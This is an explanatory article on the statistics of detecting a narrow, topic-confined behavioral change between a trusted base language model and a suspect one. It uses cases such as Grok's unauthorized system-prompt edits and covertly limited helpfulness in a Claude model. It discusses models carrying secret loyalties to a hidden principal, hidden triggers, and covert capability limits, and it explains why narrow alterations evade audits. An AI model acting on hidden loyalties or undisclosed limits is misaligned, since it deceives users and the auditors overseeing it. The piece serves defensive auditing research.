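# How many queries it takes to detect a narrow behavioral difference between two language models

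## The detection problem and its basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Most people and organizations that depend on such a model send prompts to a company's servers rather than running it themselves, so they cannot see directly whether today's model is the one they tested last month. One way to find out is to send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers. A handful of queries will reveal a change that affects every answer, but if the change affects only answers about one politician or one kind of computer code, almost all the answers will look normal.

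In the version of the problem considered here, a defender can query a base model, which they trust, and a suspect model, which somebody may have altered on purpose or by accident. If the two differ, they differ only on one set of prompts, called the altered topic, and the defender does not know which set it is. The defender must decide whether a difference exists, and each query takes time and money. "Model" here means everything that shapes the answer: the weights (the numbers set by training), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), and the software and hardware that do the computation.

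### Documented cases

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three faulty or unauthorized changes in 2025 to the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that runs on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.

The February change was the narrowest. An employee added a line to Grok's system prompt instructing it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the employee had not asked anyone at the company first, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Users found the line because xAI let them read the system prompt, and the company then removed it.

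The change in May was much more noticeable. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The topic was an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, but Newsday (2025) described exchanges about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service that veered into the same commentary. Such off-topic side effects, meaning changes in outputs on unrelated prompts, make detection far easier.

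The July incident began with an update that restored discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI's staff removed instructions one after another to find the lines responsible, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces those lines. They are general instructions about style, such as one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. None mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reader of the prompt could not easily have guessed which topics would be affected.

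Anthropic's Claude models had faults that lasted much longer. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and detailed reports from users helped the company isolate it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists the three overlapping faults that Anthropic described in a later postmortem: a routing error that hit 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Detecting these server faults poses the same statistical difficulty as detecting a difference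 confined to one topic, because the bad answers were a small part of a large and naturally variable stream.

A bug in the programming tool Claude Code comes closer to the narrow case. From March 26 to April 10, 2026, it kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that finding and confirming the cause took over a week. User complaints about this bug and two other changes were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

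All these cases were accidents or clumsy edits, but someone who wanted to tamper with a model unnoticed would have reason to keep the change narrow. A model has a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this actor the principal. Researchers have already planted such loyalties in models to test whether audits find them.

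### Why identical models give different answers

The defender cannot simply check whether two answers match. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. The usual conversion, with a setting T called the temperature, is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

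If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% probability at temperature T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model picks that token almost every time.

A model gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers, and a single answer is one draw from it. If two copies of the same model each answer a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, they will disagree 42% of the time even though they are identical. With long answers, two identical copies will rarely produce the same text.

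Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the scores shift slightly between identical requests because a server batches each request with other people's requests, and successive requests may go to different chips. Comparing two models therefore means using samples from each to compare two distributions, P for the base model and Q for the suspect model. A procedure for doing this is called a two-sample test.

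### Hypotheses, false alarms and power

The null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same for every prompt. The alternative hypothesis is that they differ on some set of prompts. For a coin, the null hypothesis might be that it lands heads half the time, and the alternative that it lands heads 60% of the time.

A test is a rule for turning data into a verdict. For example, we could flip the coin 100 times and report a difference if at least 59 flips come up heads. The false-alarm rate is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Here it is about 4%, the chance that a fair coin gives at least 59 heads. The power is the chance of reporting a difference that exists. For a coin with a 60% chance of heads, it is about 62%. With the same number of flips, changing the threshold to improve either the false-alarm rate or the power makes the other worse. Raising the threshold to 65 heads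 lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.2% but also lowers the power to 18%.

Statisticians usually choose the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, called the significance level α, and then look for a test with as much power as possible. Many tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The tester reports a difference when the p-value is below α.

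A test's power depends on the specific alternative. The 59-heads rule catches a coin with a 90% chance of heads almost every time, but one with a 51% chance only about 7% of the time. A report that a test "found no difference" therefore means little unless we know which differences the test would probably have caught. This matters a great deal for the defender, whose alternative hypothesis includes every possible topic, large or small, and every effect size. The defender must also usually estimate the base model's behavior by querying it, a disadvantage the coin flipper doesn't have, since a fair coin's behavior is already known.

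### Two measures of how far apart distributions are

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it is 0.1, because the chance of heads differs by 10 percentage points and no event has a larger difference. The distance also determines how accurately anyone can guess which distribution a sample came from. If someone picks one of the two coins at random, flips it once and shows the result, the best strategy for guessing the coin is right 55% of the time, which is half of 1 + 0.1.

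The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how much evidence an observation supplies on average. Each flip favors one hypothesis over the other by a likelihood ratio. Heads is 1.2 times as likely from the 60% coin as from the fair one (0.6 / 0.5), and tails is 0.8 times as likely (0.4 / 0.5). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over flips of the 60% coin:

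0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

In general, the KL divergence is the sum, over all outcomes x, of Q(x) × ln(Q(x) / P(x)). The logarithms add up across independent flips, so 100 flips of the 60% coin give an average total of about 2.0, which corresponds to odds of roughly 7.5 to 1 in favor of the right answer. Swapping the two coins gives a slightly different value, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

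The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the base coin has tails on both sides and the suspect coin shows heads once in 100 flips on average. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite because heads is impossible under the null hypothesis. A single head therefore proves that the coin is not the base coin, although the defender may need many flips to see one. Similarly, a single response can prove that a model differs from the base model if it shows a behavior the base model never shows, but not if the base model shows that behavior fairly often.

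### Topic share, on-topic effect and base rate

To apply any of this to text, the defender can score each answer yes or no for some behavior, such as refusing a request or praising a certain company. The scorer may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model. Each scored answer then works like a coin flip, and three quantities describe the problem:

- The topic share, *s*, is the fraction of the defender's prompts that fall on the altered topic.
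- The on-topic effect, *d*, is the change in the rate of the scored behavior on the altered topic. It is negative if the behavior becomes rarer.
- The base rate, *b*, is how often the scored behavior appears when nobody has altered anything, including the scorer's own false alarms.

Every later formula uses these letters in place of the sources' own. For example, if *b* is 5%, *d* is 40 percentage points and *s* is 1%, the suspect model shows the behavior in 45% of its answers on the altered topic and 5% elsewhere. Its rate over all prompts is *b* + *sd*, or 5.4%, compared with 5% for the base model. Treating *b* as one number is a simplification, because real models refuse, praise or hedge more on some subjects than others.

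The topic share, *s*, depends on which prompts the defender sends. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits, invisible to users, on how well it would help build cutting-edge language models. The system card (the safety document published with the model) estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, in a passage quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). *s* would have been about 0.0003 for a defender who drew prompts at random from that traffic, but close to 1 for one who asked only about training infrastructure. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers protested within hours and that the company apologized and promised to make the limits visible. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), such requests go to an Opus model instead.

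### What the defender does not know

A defender may want to know whether anything has changed, whether behavior has changed on some topic, or which topic it is. With a drawer of 1,000 coins, this is like asking whether anyone has opened the drawer, whether any coin is now biased, and which coin that is. Finding the biased coin answers all three questions, but signs that someone opened the drawer don't show whether any coin is biased.

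The distinction matters in practice because harmless changes are common. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Nebius AI declined to give details but said it makes changes regularly. They acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. After such an alert, a defender worried about tampering would still have to do most of the work of determining whether it had occurred.

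An unknown topic is also a different problem from an unknown behavior. A defender who suspects that the model now refuses certain requests, but doesn't know which ones, knows what to score and lacks only the topic. If the behavior is unknown too, the defender has to score many behaviors or compare whole texts, and either approach adds chance variation. The value of *d* depends on both the topic and the behavior being scored. Under the original limits on Claude Fable 5, for example, the model still answered the affected requests, but less well. A defender who counted refusals could have asked only about the restricted topic and still measured an on-topic effect of about zero.

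### Levels of access

How much the defender can learn from one query depends on what the defender can see. With output-only access, the defender sees only the text of the answer, as a chatbot user normally does.

With log-probability access, the defender also receives the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens at each position. This is like seeing a slightly noisy measurement of a coin's bias along with the result of each flip. Providers often withhold these numbers. Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, with between 5 and 20 values per token.

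Weight access means the defender has the model's parameters and can record its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can get it for a model with published weights. It is the fullest of the three levels, but comparing weights alone would have missed the Grok incidents, which came from changes to the model's instructions.

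## Counting the queries when prompts are drawn at random

A defender who does not know which topic was altered can send both models prompts drawn at random from a broad pool and compare how often the scored behavior appears. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how often the base model shows the behavior.

Suppose the altered topic covers one prompt in a thousand (*s* = 0.001) and the alteration raises the behavior's rate there by 50 percentage points (*d* = 0.5). The counts below are for this case, first with a base rate of *b* = 0 and then with *b* = 0.05.

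### When the base model never shows the behavior

If *b* is 0, a single sighting proves that the models differ. A random prompt falls on the altered topic with probability *s*, and the suspect model then shows the behavior with probability *d*, so each query has a chance *sd* of producing a sighting. The chance that *n* independent queries all miss is (1 − *sd*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one sighting is therefore

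1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ

Since (1 − *sd*)ⁿ is slightly smaller than e^(−*nsd*), the defender can hold the miss rate below any chosen level with

*n* = ln(1 / miss rate) / (*sd*)

In the example, *sd* is 0.0005, or one query in 2,000. A miss rate of 5% gives ln(20) ≈ 3.0, so about 6,000 queries to the suspect model give a 95% chance of at least one sighting. About 3,200 give an 80% chance. The count is proportional to 1/(*sd*), so the defender needs twice as many queries if the topic is half as large or the effect half as strong. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) derives the same formula for hidden triggers. If one prompt in 1,000 sets off the bad behavior every time, the first sighting takes 1,000 queries on average, and 2,996 queries give a 95% chance of at least one.

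A base rate of zero is hard to confirm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A behavior that never appeared in a modest test of the base model may therefore still occur there occasionally, and if it does, seeing it once in the suspect model does not prove that the two models differ.

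### When the base model sometimes shows it

Now let *b* be 5%. On random prompts, the base model shows the behavior in 5% of its answers and the suspect model in 5.05%. The defender has to detect a gap of *sd* between two measured rates that both vary by chance.

With *n* queries per model, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance fluctuation) is about √(2*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*). To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting gaps in either direction, the defender reports a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. These two multipliers are the z-values of the normal curve. Setting *sd* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

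*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*b*(1 − *b*) / (*sd*)²

The squared sum is 7.85, so the example requires 7.85 × 0.095 / 0.00000025, or about 3 million queries per model. With that many queries, the defender expects about 150,000 sightings from the base model and 151,500 from the suspect model, and the standard error of the gap is about 530 sightings. With 6,000 queries per model, the expected counts would be 300 and 303, a gap too small to detect reliably when the standard error is 24.

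A defender who cares only about increases can use a one-sided test, which lowers the count to about 2.3 million. A very large stored sample of base-model answers would remove one of the two sources of noise, and the defender would then need about 1.5 million queries to the suspect model. No test that uses only the two totals needs far fewer queries than this.

A defender who knows the topic needs far fewer prompts, because the rates to compare are then 5% and 55%. The two models' variances now differ a lot, so their sum, *b*(1 − *b*) + (*b* + *d*)(1 − *b* − *d*), replaces 2*b*(1 − *b*), and the formula gives about 10 prompts per model. The normal curve is a poor approximation for such small samples. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements of the results directly, has only 53% power with 10 prompts per model and reaches 80% with 14. A random sample of 3 million prompts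 would include about 3,000 on the altered topic, over 200 times as many as the defender would have needed if they had known the topic, and the other 2,997,000 would add only noise.

The same arithmetic limits ordinary safety testing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that distinguishing a model with a 1% rate of harmful answers from one with a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 prompts per model, or 3,679 with a one-sided test. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives a 22.6% chance of detecting that difference. But if a model's true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%.

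The table compares the two counts for other values of *s* and *d*. The last column uses the sum of the two models' variances, which matters only in the upper rows.

| Topic share *s* | On-topic effect *d* | Queries to the suspect model for a 95% chance of one sighting (*b* = 0) | Queries per model for 80% power (*b* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (topic known) | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 (topic known) | 0.1 | 29 | 140 |
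| 0.1 | 0.5 | 59 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 300 | 8,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 600 | 31,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 750,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 6,000 | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 30,000 | 75 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 60,000 | 300 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 300,000 | 7.5 billion |

### Where the linear count becomes quadratic

When both rates are small, the formula with the two variances simplifies to

*n* ≈ (7.85 / *sd*) × (1 + 2*b* / *sd*)

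The count is linear in 1/(*sd*) when *b* is far below *sd*, because the bracket is then close to 1, and quadratic in 1/(*sd*) when *b* is far above *sd*, because the second term dominates. The two terms are equal at *b* = *sd*/2, so the crossover lies near *b* = *sd*. When *b* is far below *sd*, the normal approximation is crude, and the argument from a single sighting gives a better constant, about 3 instead of 7.85. In the running example, *b* is 100 times *sd*, so the defender is well within the quadratic case.

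For a narrow topic, the crossover is at a very low base rate. With *sd* = 0.0005, the defender gets roughly the linear count only if the scored behavior appears in fewer than about one in 2,000 of the base model's answers. OpenAI's deception monitor exceeded that rate, flagging 0.17% of the o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, a figure that *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) takes from the model's system card. At that base rate, the example would require about 120,000 queries per model.

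Scorer errors can have this effect by themselves. Suppose the base model never shows the behavior, but the scorer wrongly flags 1% of innocent answers. Then *b* is 0.01 and the defender needs about 640,000 queries per model instead of 6,000 queries to one. Missed cases add to the cost, because they shrink *d*. Srivastava writes the flagged rate for an imperfect detector as

true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

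Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the behavior that it leaves unflagged. The last term is the minimum flagged rate, however rare the real behavior is. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity lowers the on-topic effect from 0.5 to 0.445 and raises the number of queries needed to about 800,000 per model.

When the base model never shows the behavior, a person can check the answers that the scorer flags. Among 6,000 answers, a scorer with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 60 by mistake, few enough to read. If the reader reliably recognizes the mistakes, the effective base rate falls back toward zero. This doesn't work when the base model does praise the company or refuse the request 5% of the time, because those flags are correct. It also doesn't help when the alteration removes a behavior, such as giving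 a warning, because a missing warning doesn't show that the model was altered if the base model sometimes omits it too.

### Sending the same prompts to both models

So far the two models have received separate random samples of prompts. In a paired design, the defender sends each prompt to both models and compares the two answers. Some prompts trigger the behavior far more often than others, and pairing prevents one model from getting more of those prompts by luck.

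Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the base model shows the behavior on prompt *x*. The variance of one scored answer has two parts:

*b*(1 − *b*) = average of *b*(*x*)(1 − *b*(*x*)) + variance of *b*(*x*) across prompts

The first part comes from the random choice of tokens, and the second from differences between prompts. Pairing leaves only the first part, so the average of *b*(*x*)(1 − *b*(*x*)) replaces *b*(1 − *b*) in the quadratic count.

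How much pairing reduces the number of prompts needed depends on how the 5% rate is spread across prompts. If every prompt has a 5% chance of producing the behavior, pairing doesn't reduce the number. If one prompt in ten has a 50% chance and the rest have none, the average variance within a prompt is 0.025, and the number falls from 3 million to about 1.6 million. The reduction is largest when the behavior always appears on 5% of prompts and never on the others, because then two identical models never disagree.

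Differences between prompts can be very large, even when only the wording changes. Angell and colleagues tested Phi-4 on harmful requests that another model had rewritten without changing their meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewrites. A defender who pairs prompts should therefore keep the wording identical.

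To analyze paired results, the defender can set aside every prompt on which the two scores agree. If the models are identical, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether more disagreements go in one direction than chance would plausibly produce.

Deterministic decoding removes the remaining noise. If both models always choose the most likely token, and the alteration leaves off-topic answers unchanged, then any changed answer proves that the models differ. The count becomes linear again, with *d* now the fraction of on-topic prompts whose answers change. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses this idea to detect tampering with image classifiers. The owner records the original model's labels for a secret set of inputs, later sends the same inputs to the deployed copy, and reports tampering if any label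 has changed. False alarms cannot happen if the original is deterministic. If each input has a 1% chance of exposing the change, about 460 inputs give a 99% chance of detecting it.

For language models, this approach has two weaknesses. The first is that a hosted model's answers still change occasionally at temperature zero. In the example, the approach works only if these harmless changes affect fewer than about one answer in 2,000. If they affected 1%, the defender would have to measure how often the base model's answers differ between repeated runs and look for a small excess over that rate. This would take about as many queries as using a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of answers.

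The other weakness is that deterministic answers show only whether the most likely token has changed. Suppose the model answers on-topic questions with a single "yes" or "no". If the alteration raises the chance of "yes" from 5% to 55% on each of these questions, those answers all flip from "no" to "yes", and about 3,000 random prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flipped answer. If it raises the chance only to 45%, the answers all stay "no" and the defender detects no difference.

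### What zero sightings rule out

A defender who sees no sightings at all can still put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate per query were *r*, a clean run of *n* queries would have probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives the 95% upper bound:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

Any higher rate would have produced a run with no harmful answers less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts put the upper limit on the rate at 0.57%, or one in 174, and zero in 2,100 put it at 0.14%. One harmful answer would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

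A developer who wants to show "five nines" reliability, meaning at most one failure in 100,000, needs about 300,000 queries without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of samples required for tight bounds on such rare failures as prohibitively large.

For the defender, the bound applies only to the product *sd*, not to *s* or *d* separately. A clean run of 6,000 queries limits *sd* to 0.0005. The suspect model could still misbehave every time on a topic that covers one prompt in 2,000, or one time in 20 on a topic that covers 1% of prompts.

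Shorter clean runs are weak evidence that a model is unaltered. In the running example with *b* = 0, the altered model would produce no sighting in 520 random prompts 77% of the time. A defender who initially thought the model equally likely to be unaltered or altered in this way should still put the chance of alteration at 44% after such a run, and at about 5% after a clean run of 6,000.

The bound also assumes independent prompts, but many test sets contain dozens of variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur finds that the effective size of a test set is 29% of its actual size, so 6,000 queries would be equivalent to roughly 1,800 independent ones. Narrow alterations are especially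 likely to cause this problem, because prompts from one template tend to be all on the altered topic or all off it.

Finally, the limit holds only for the pool the prompts came from. Kaur points out that a clean run on test prompts places no limit on the rate in real use unless something links the two. If the pool contains no prompts on an altered topic, then *s* = 0 for that topic, and no number of queries drawn from the pool will detect the change.

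### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

Because direct counting takes so many queries, several groups have looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare behaviors with fewer. One approach is to measure the behavior in a modified model where it is common, then use the result to estimate its rate in the original model.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes such answers more likely. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This technique, called importance sampling, requires access to the model's weights here. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

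Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version modified not to refuse. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate the logarithm of that rate to the original model. They used this to predict which requests that had drawn no compliance in 100 tries would draw it within 100,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. A commenter on their post objected that the two versions may fail in different ways. For example, if the original model's typical insult is "buffoon" and the unsafe version's is "numbskull", the trend will track only "numbskull" and give too low a rate.

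Reichherzer and colleagues compare a base model with a fine-tuned one, much as the defender does. They trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens safely, and counted how often it still wrote an unsafe comparison. Two thousand answers per model typically contained no failures, so they could not tell whether training had helped. Telling the two failure rates apart by direct counting took a few hundred thousand answers. Their method exaggerates the difference between the models' token probabilities until failures become common, then uses the probabilities of the sampled failures to extrapolate back to the original failure rates. With about 1,000 scored answers per measurement, plus a larger number of unscored ones, 37 of 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of the direct counts. When they applied importance sampling to tasks on which the code could fail in several ways,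 it sometimes missed the main kind of failure, and one estimate was about 1/77 of the true count.

These savings apply to prompts and failures that the evaluator has already chosen. They would help a defender measure *b* or *d* on a suspected topic, but not find the topic.

Forecasting across prompts is closer to the defender's problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that the model shows the behavior on each test prompt, even when no sampled answer shows it. They convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above each score. The plot is often nearly straight at the highest scores, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to predict *p* for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, their predictions were within a factor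 of ten of the true value in 86% of tests on misuse, most of which involved requests for help making dangerous substances.

The extrapolation works only if the riskiest prompts in the large set resemble the riskiest ones in the small set. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be far too low when the small sample lacks a rare kind of input. They tested eleven models on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, in one case by a factor of about 60, though they chose that case to illustrate a large error. They greatly reduced such errors by retraining the model so that its risk scores followed the line more closely, but that does not help a defender who must judge the suspect model as it is.

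A deliberately narrow alteration is close to the worst case for this kind of forecast. Scores on cooking and tax questions follow a smooth line whether or not someone changed the answers about one politician. Schwarzer and Niekum argue more generally that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rest. The defender can learn much more from an on-topic prompt by reading exact probabilities than from a single yes-or-no score, but must still draw such a prompt at random. With *s* = 0.001, it takes about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

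Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often random inputs make a given token the top choice of a transformer with one to four layers, for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search through possible inputs often find no trigger and return an estimate of zero. A method that recombines the model's internal activations avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate the rarest rates. Their own method, which moves through activation space in small steps toward the rare outcome, is less biased, but the older recombination method scores better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily than overestimates. All of these methods require a known target token, which the defender of a large model usually does not have.

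## Limits that hold for every test

The query counts so far apply to particular tests, such as waiting for one sighting or comparing two totals. A better test might need fewer queries. A lower bound limits how many fewer by proving that every possible test makes errors at some minimum rate when it has too few queries. The bound does not provide a test that reaches this minimum, so it is most informative when a known test comes close to it.

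Most lower bounds of this kind are minimax, meaning they apply to a test's worst-case performance. Without that condition, few meaningful bounds would hold for every test, because a defender who asks only about one politician does very well if that politician happens to be the altered topic, and no general method can beat that.

### Le Cam's two-point method

The simplest lower bounds use a method by the statistician Lucien Le Cam, which Kandasamy explains in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds*. The method compares the base model with a single altered model and shows that their answers are too similar for any test to tell them apart reliably. Let Pₙ be the distribution of all *n* prompts and answers if the suspect model is unaltered, and Qₙ the distribution if it is altered. The proof has three steps.

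1. Any test amounts to a set A of possible results on which it reports a difference. Its false-alarm rate is Pₙ(A) and its miss rate is 1 − Qₙ(A), so the two add up to 1 − (Qₙ(A) − Pₙ(A)). By the definition of total variation distance, the sum is at least 1 − TV(Pₙ, Qₙ).

2. Let *t* be the average total variation distance between the two models' answers to an on-topic prompt. A random prompt falls on the topic with probability *s*, and everywhere else the answers have the same distribution. One query therefore separates the models by a distance of *st*.

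3. Imagine running the two models side by side on the same prompts, with their random choices linked so that their answers agree as often as possible. A distance of *st* allows agreement with probability 1 − *st* on each query, and so on all *n* queries with probability (1 − *st*)ⁿ. Whenever all the answers agree, the test must give both models the same verdict. The distance between Pₙ and Qₙ is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *st*)ⁿ.

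Together, the steps give

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ (1 − *st*)ⁿ

If the defender records only a yes-or-no score and the effect is equally strong on every on-topic prompt, *t* is the size of the on-topic effect *d*. Reading the whole answer can make *t* larger but never smaller. The bound holds even if the defender knows the base model's behavior perfectly, so it also holds for anyone who knows less.

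In the running example, *s* is 0.001 and *t* is 0.5, so *st* is 0.0005. After 100 random queries, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95, compared with 1 for a defender who ignores the answers and guesses. The minimum falls to 0.61 after 1,000 queries and to 0.05 after 6,000. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power has error rates that add up to 0.25, so it needs at least 2,772 queries.

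When the base rate is zero, the single-sighting rule reaches this bound, so no test of random prompts can improve on the linear count.

*The Verification Tax* (2026) applies Le Cam's method to calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For each of five benchmarks, it computes a floor below which no method could verify an improvement. Only MMLU, with 14,042 questions, has a floor safely below 0.05.

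### Why the two-point bound is weak when the base rate is not zero

The bound stays at 2,772 queries when the base rate rises to 5%, but comparing totals takes about 3 million per model. Much of this gap arises because the two-point argument uses one specific altered model, and the best test for distinguishing it from the original can use the topic on which they differ. That test would discard the 999 of every 1,000 random prompts that are off-topic and compare only the rest. Since 14 on-topic prompts per model are enough for 80% power, about 14,000 random prompts per model would be enough.

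Another version of the bound, also in Kandasamy's notes, uses the KL divergence:

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½ e^(−*n* × KL per query)

Suppose the defender knows *b* exactly but keeps only the total number of flagged answers from the suspect model. The KL divergence per query is then about (*sd*)² / (2*b*(1 − *b*)), or 0.0000026 in the example, and a summed error of 0.25 takes at least 260,000 queries. The ordinary test needs about 1.5 million in this situation, roughly six times the bound. Both numbers are quadratic in 1/(*sd*), so no analysis of the totals can make the query count linear in 1/(*sd*). To do much better, the defender has to use the record of which prompts produced the flagged answers.

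A bound for a defender who sees everything except the topic has to average over topics. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) gives the general form. Draw an altered model at random, generate data from it, and call the resulting mixture of distributions Q̄. The worst-case error of any test is at least

½ × (1 − TV(Pₙ, Q̄))

A test that does well on every topic must also do well on the mixture, so if the mixture resembles the base model's data, no test can do well on every topic.

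### Choosing prompts in light of earlier answers

The limit from the mixture argument also applies when the defender chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers, instead of sampling prompts at random. Suppose the altered topic is equally likely to be any of *K* topics, and each prompt touches exactly one of them.

Imagine that the defender runs the full strategy on the base model. The *n* queries touch at most *n* topics. The altered topic has no influence on this run, so the chance that it is among those touched is at most *n*/*K*. If it is not, the altered model would have given answers with the same distribution at every step, which would have led the defender to choose the same prompts and reach the same verdict. The power can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most *n*/*K*, and

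false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − *n*/*K*

With 1,000 equally likely topics, a summed error of 0.25 takes at least 750 queries. If the base model never shows the behavior and the altered model always shows it on the affected topic, a defender can reach this limit by asking one question about each of 750 topics and reporting a difference if the behavior appears. Random prompts would require 1,386 queries because they repeat some topics. Using earlier answers to choose later questions saves no queries in this case, because until the behavior appears, the answers are the same as an unaltered model would give.

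If the on-topic distance is *t* rather than 1, each query on the altered topic produces a different answer with probability at most *t*, and the bound becomes 1 − *tn*/*K*. For *t* = 0.5, a test needs at least 1,500 queries. If the base rate is zero, asking twice about every topic takes 2,000 queries and gives a 75% chance of seeing a different answer at least once.

A nonzero base rate raises the minimum. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) analyzes a tester who looks for one anomalous trigger among many candidates and sees only noisy samples. The evidence against a candidate accumulates in proportion to the number of visits it receives, and those visits average *n*/*K*. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to *K* divided by the KL divergence of one on-topic answer. One way to get explicit numbers is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that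 total variation is at most √(KL/2). It gives

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(*n* × KL / (2*K*))

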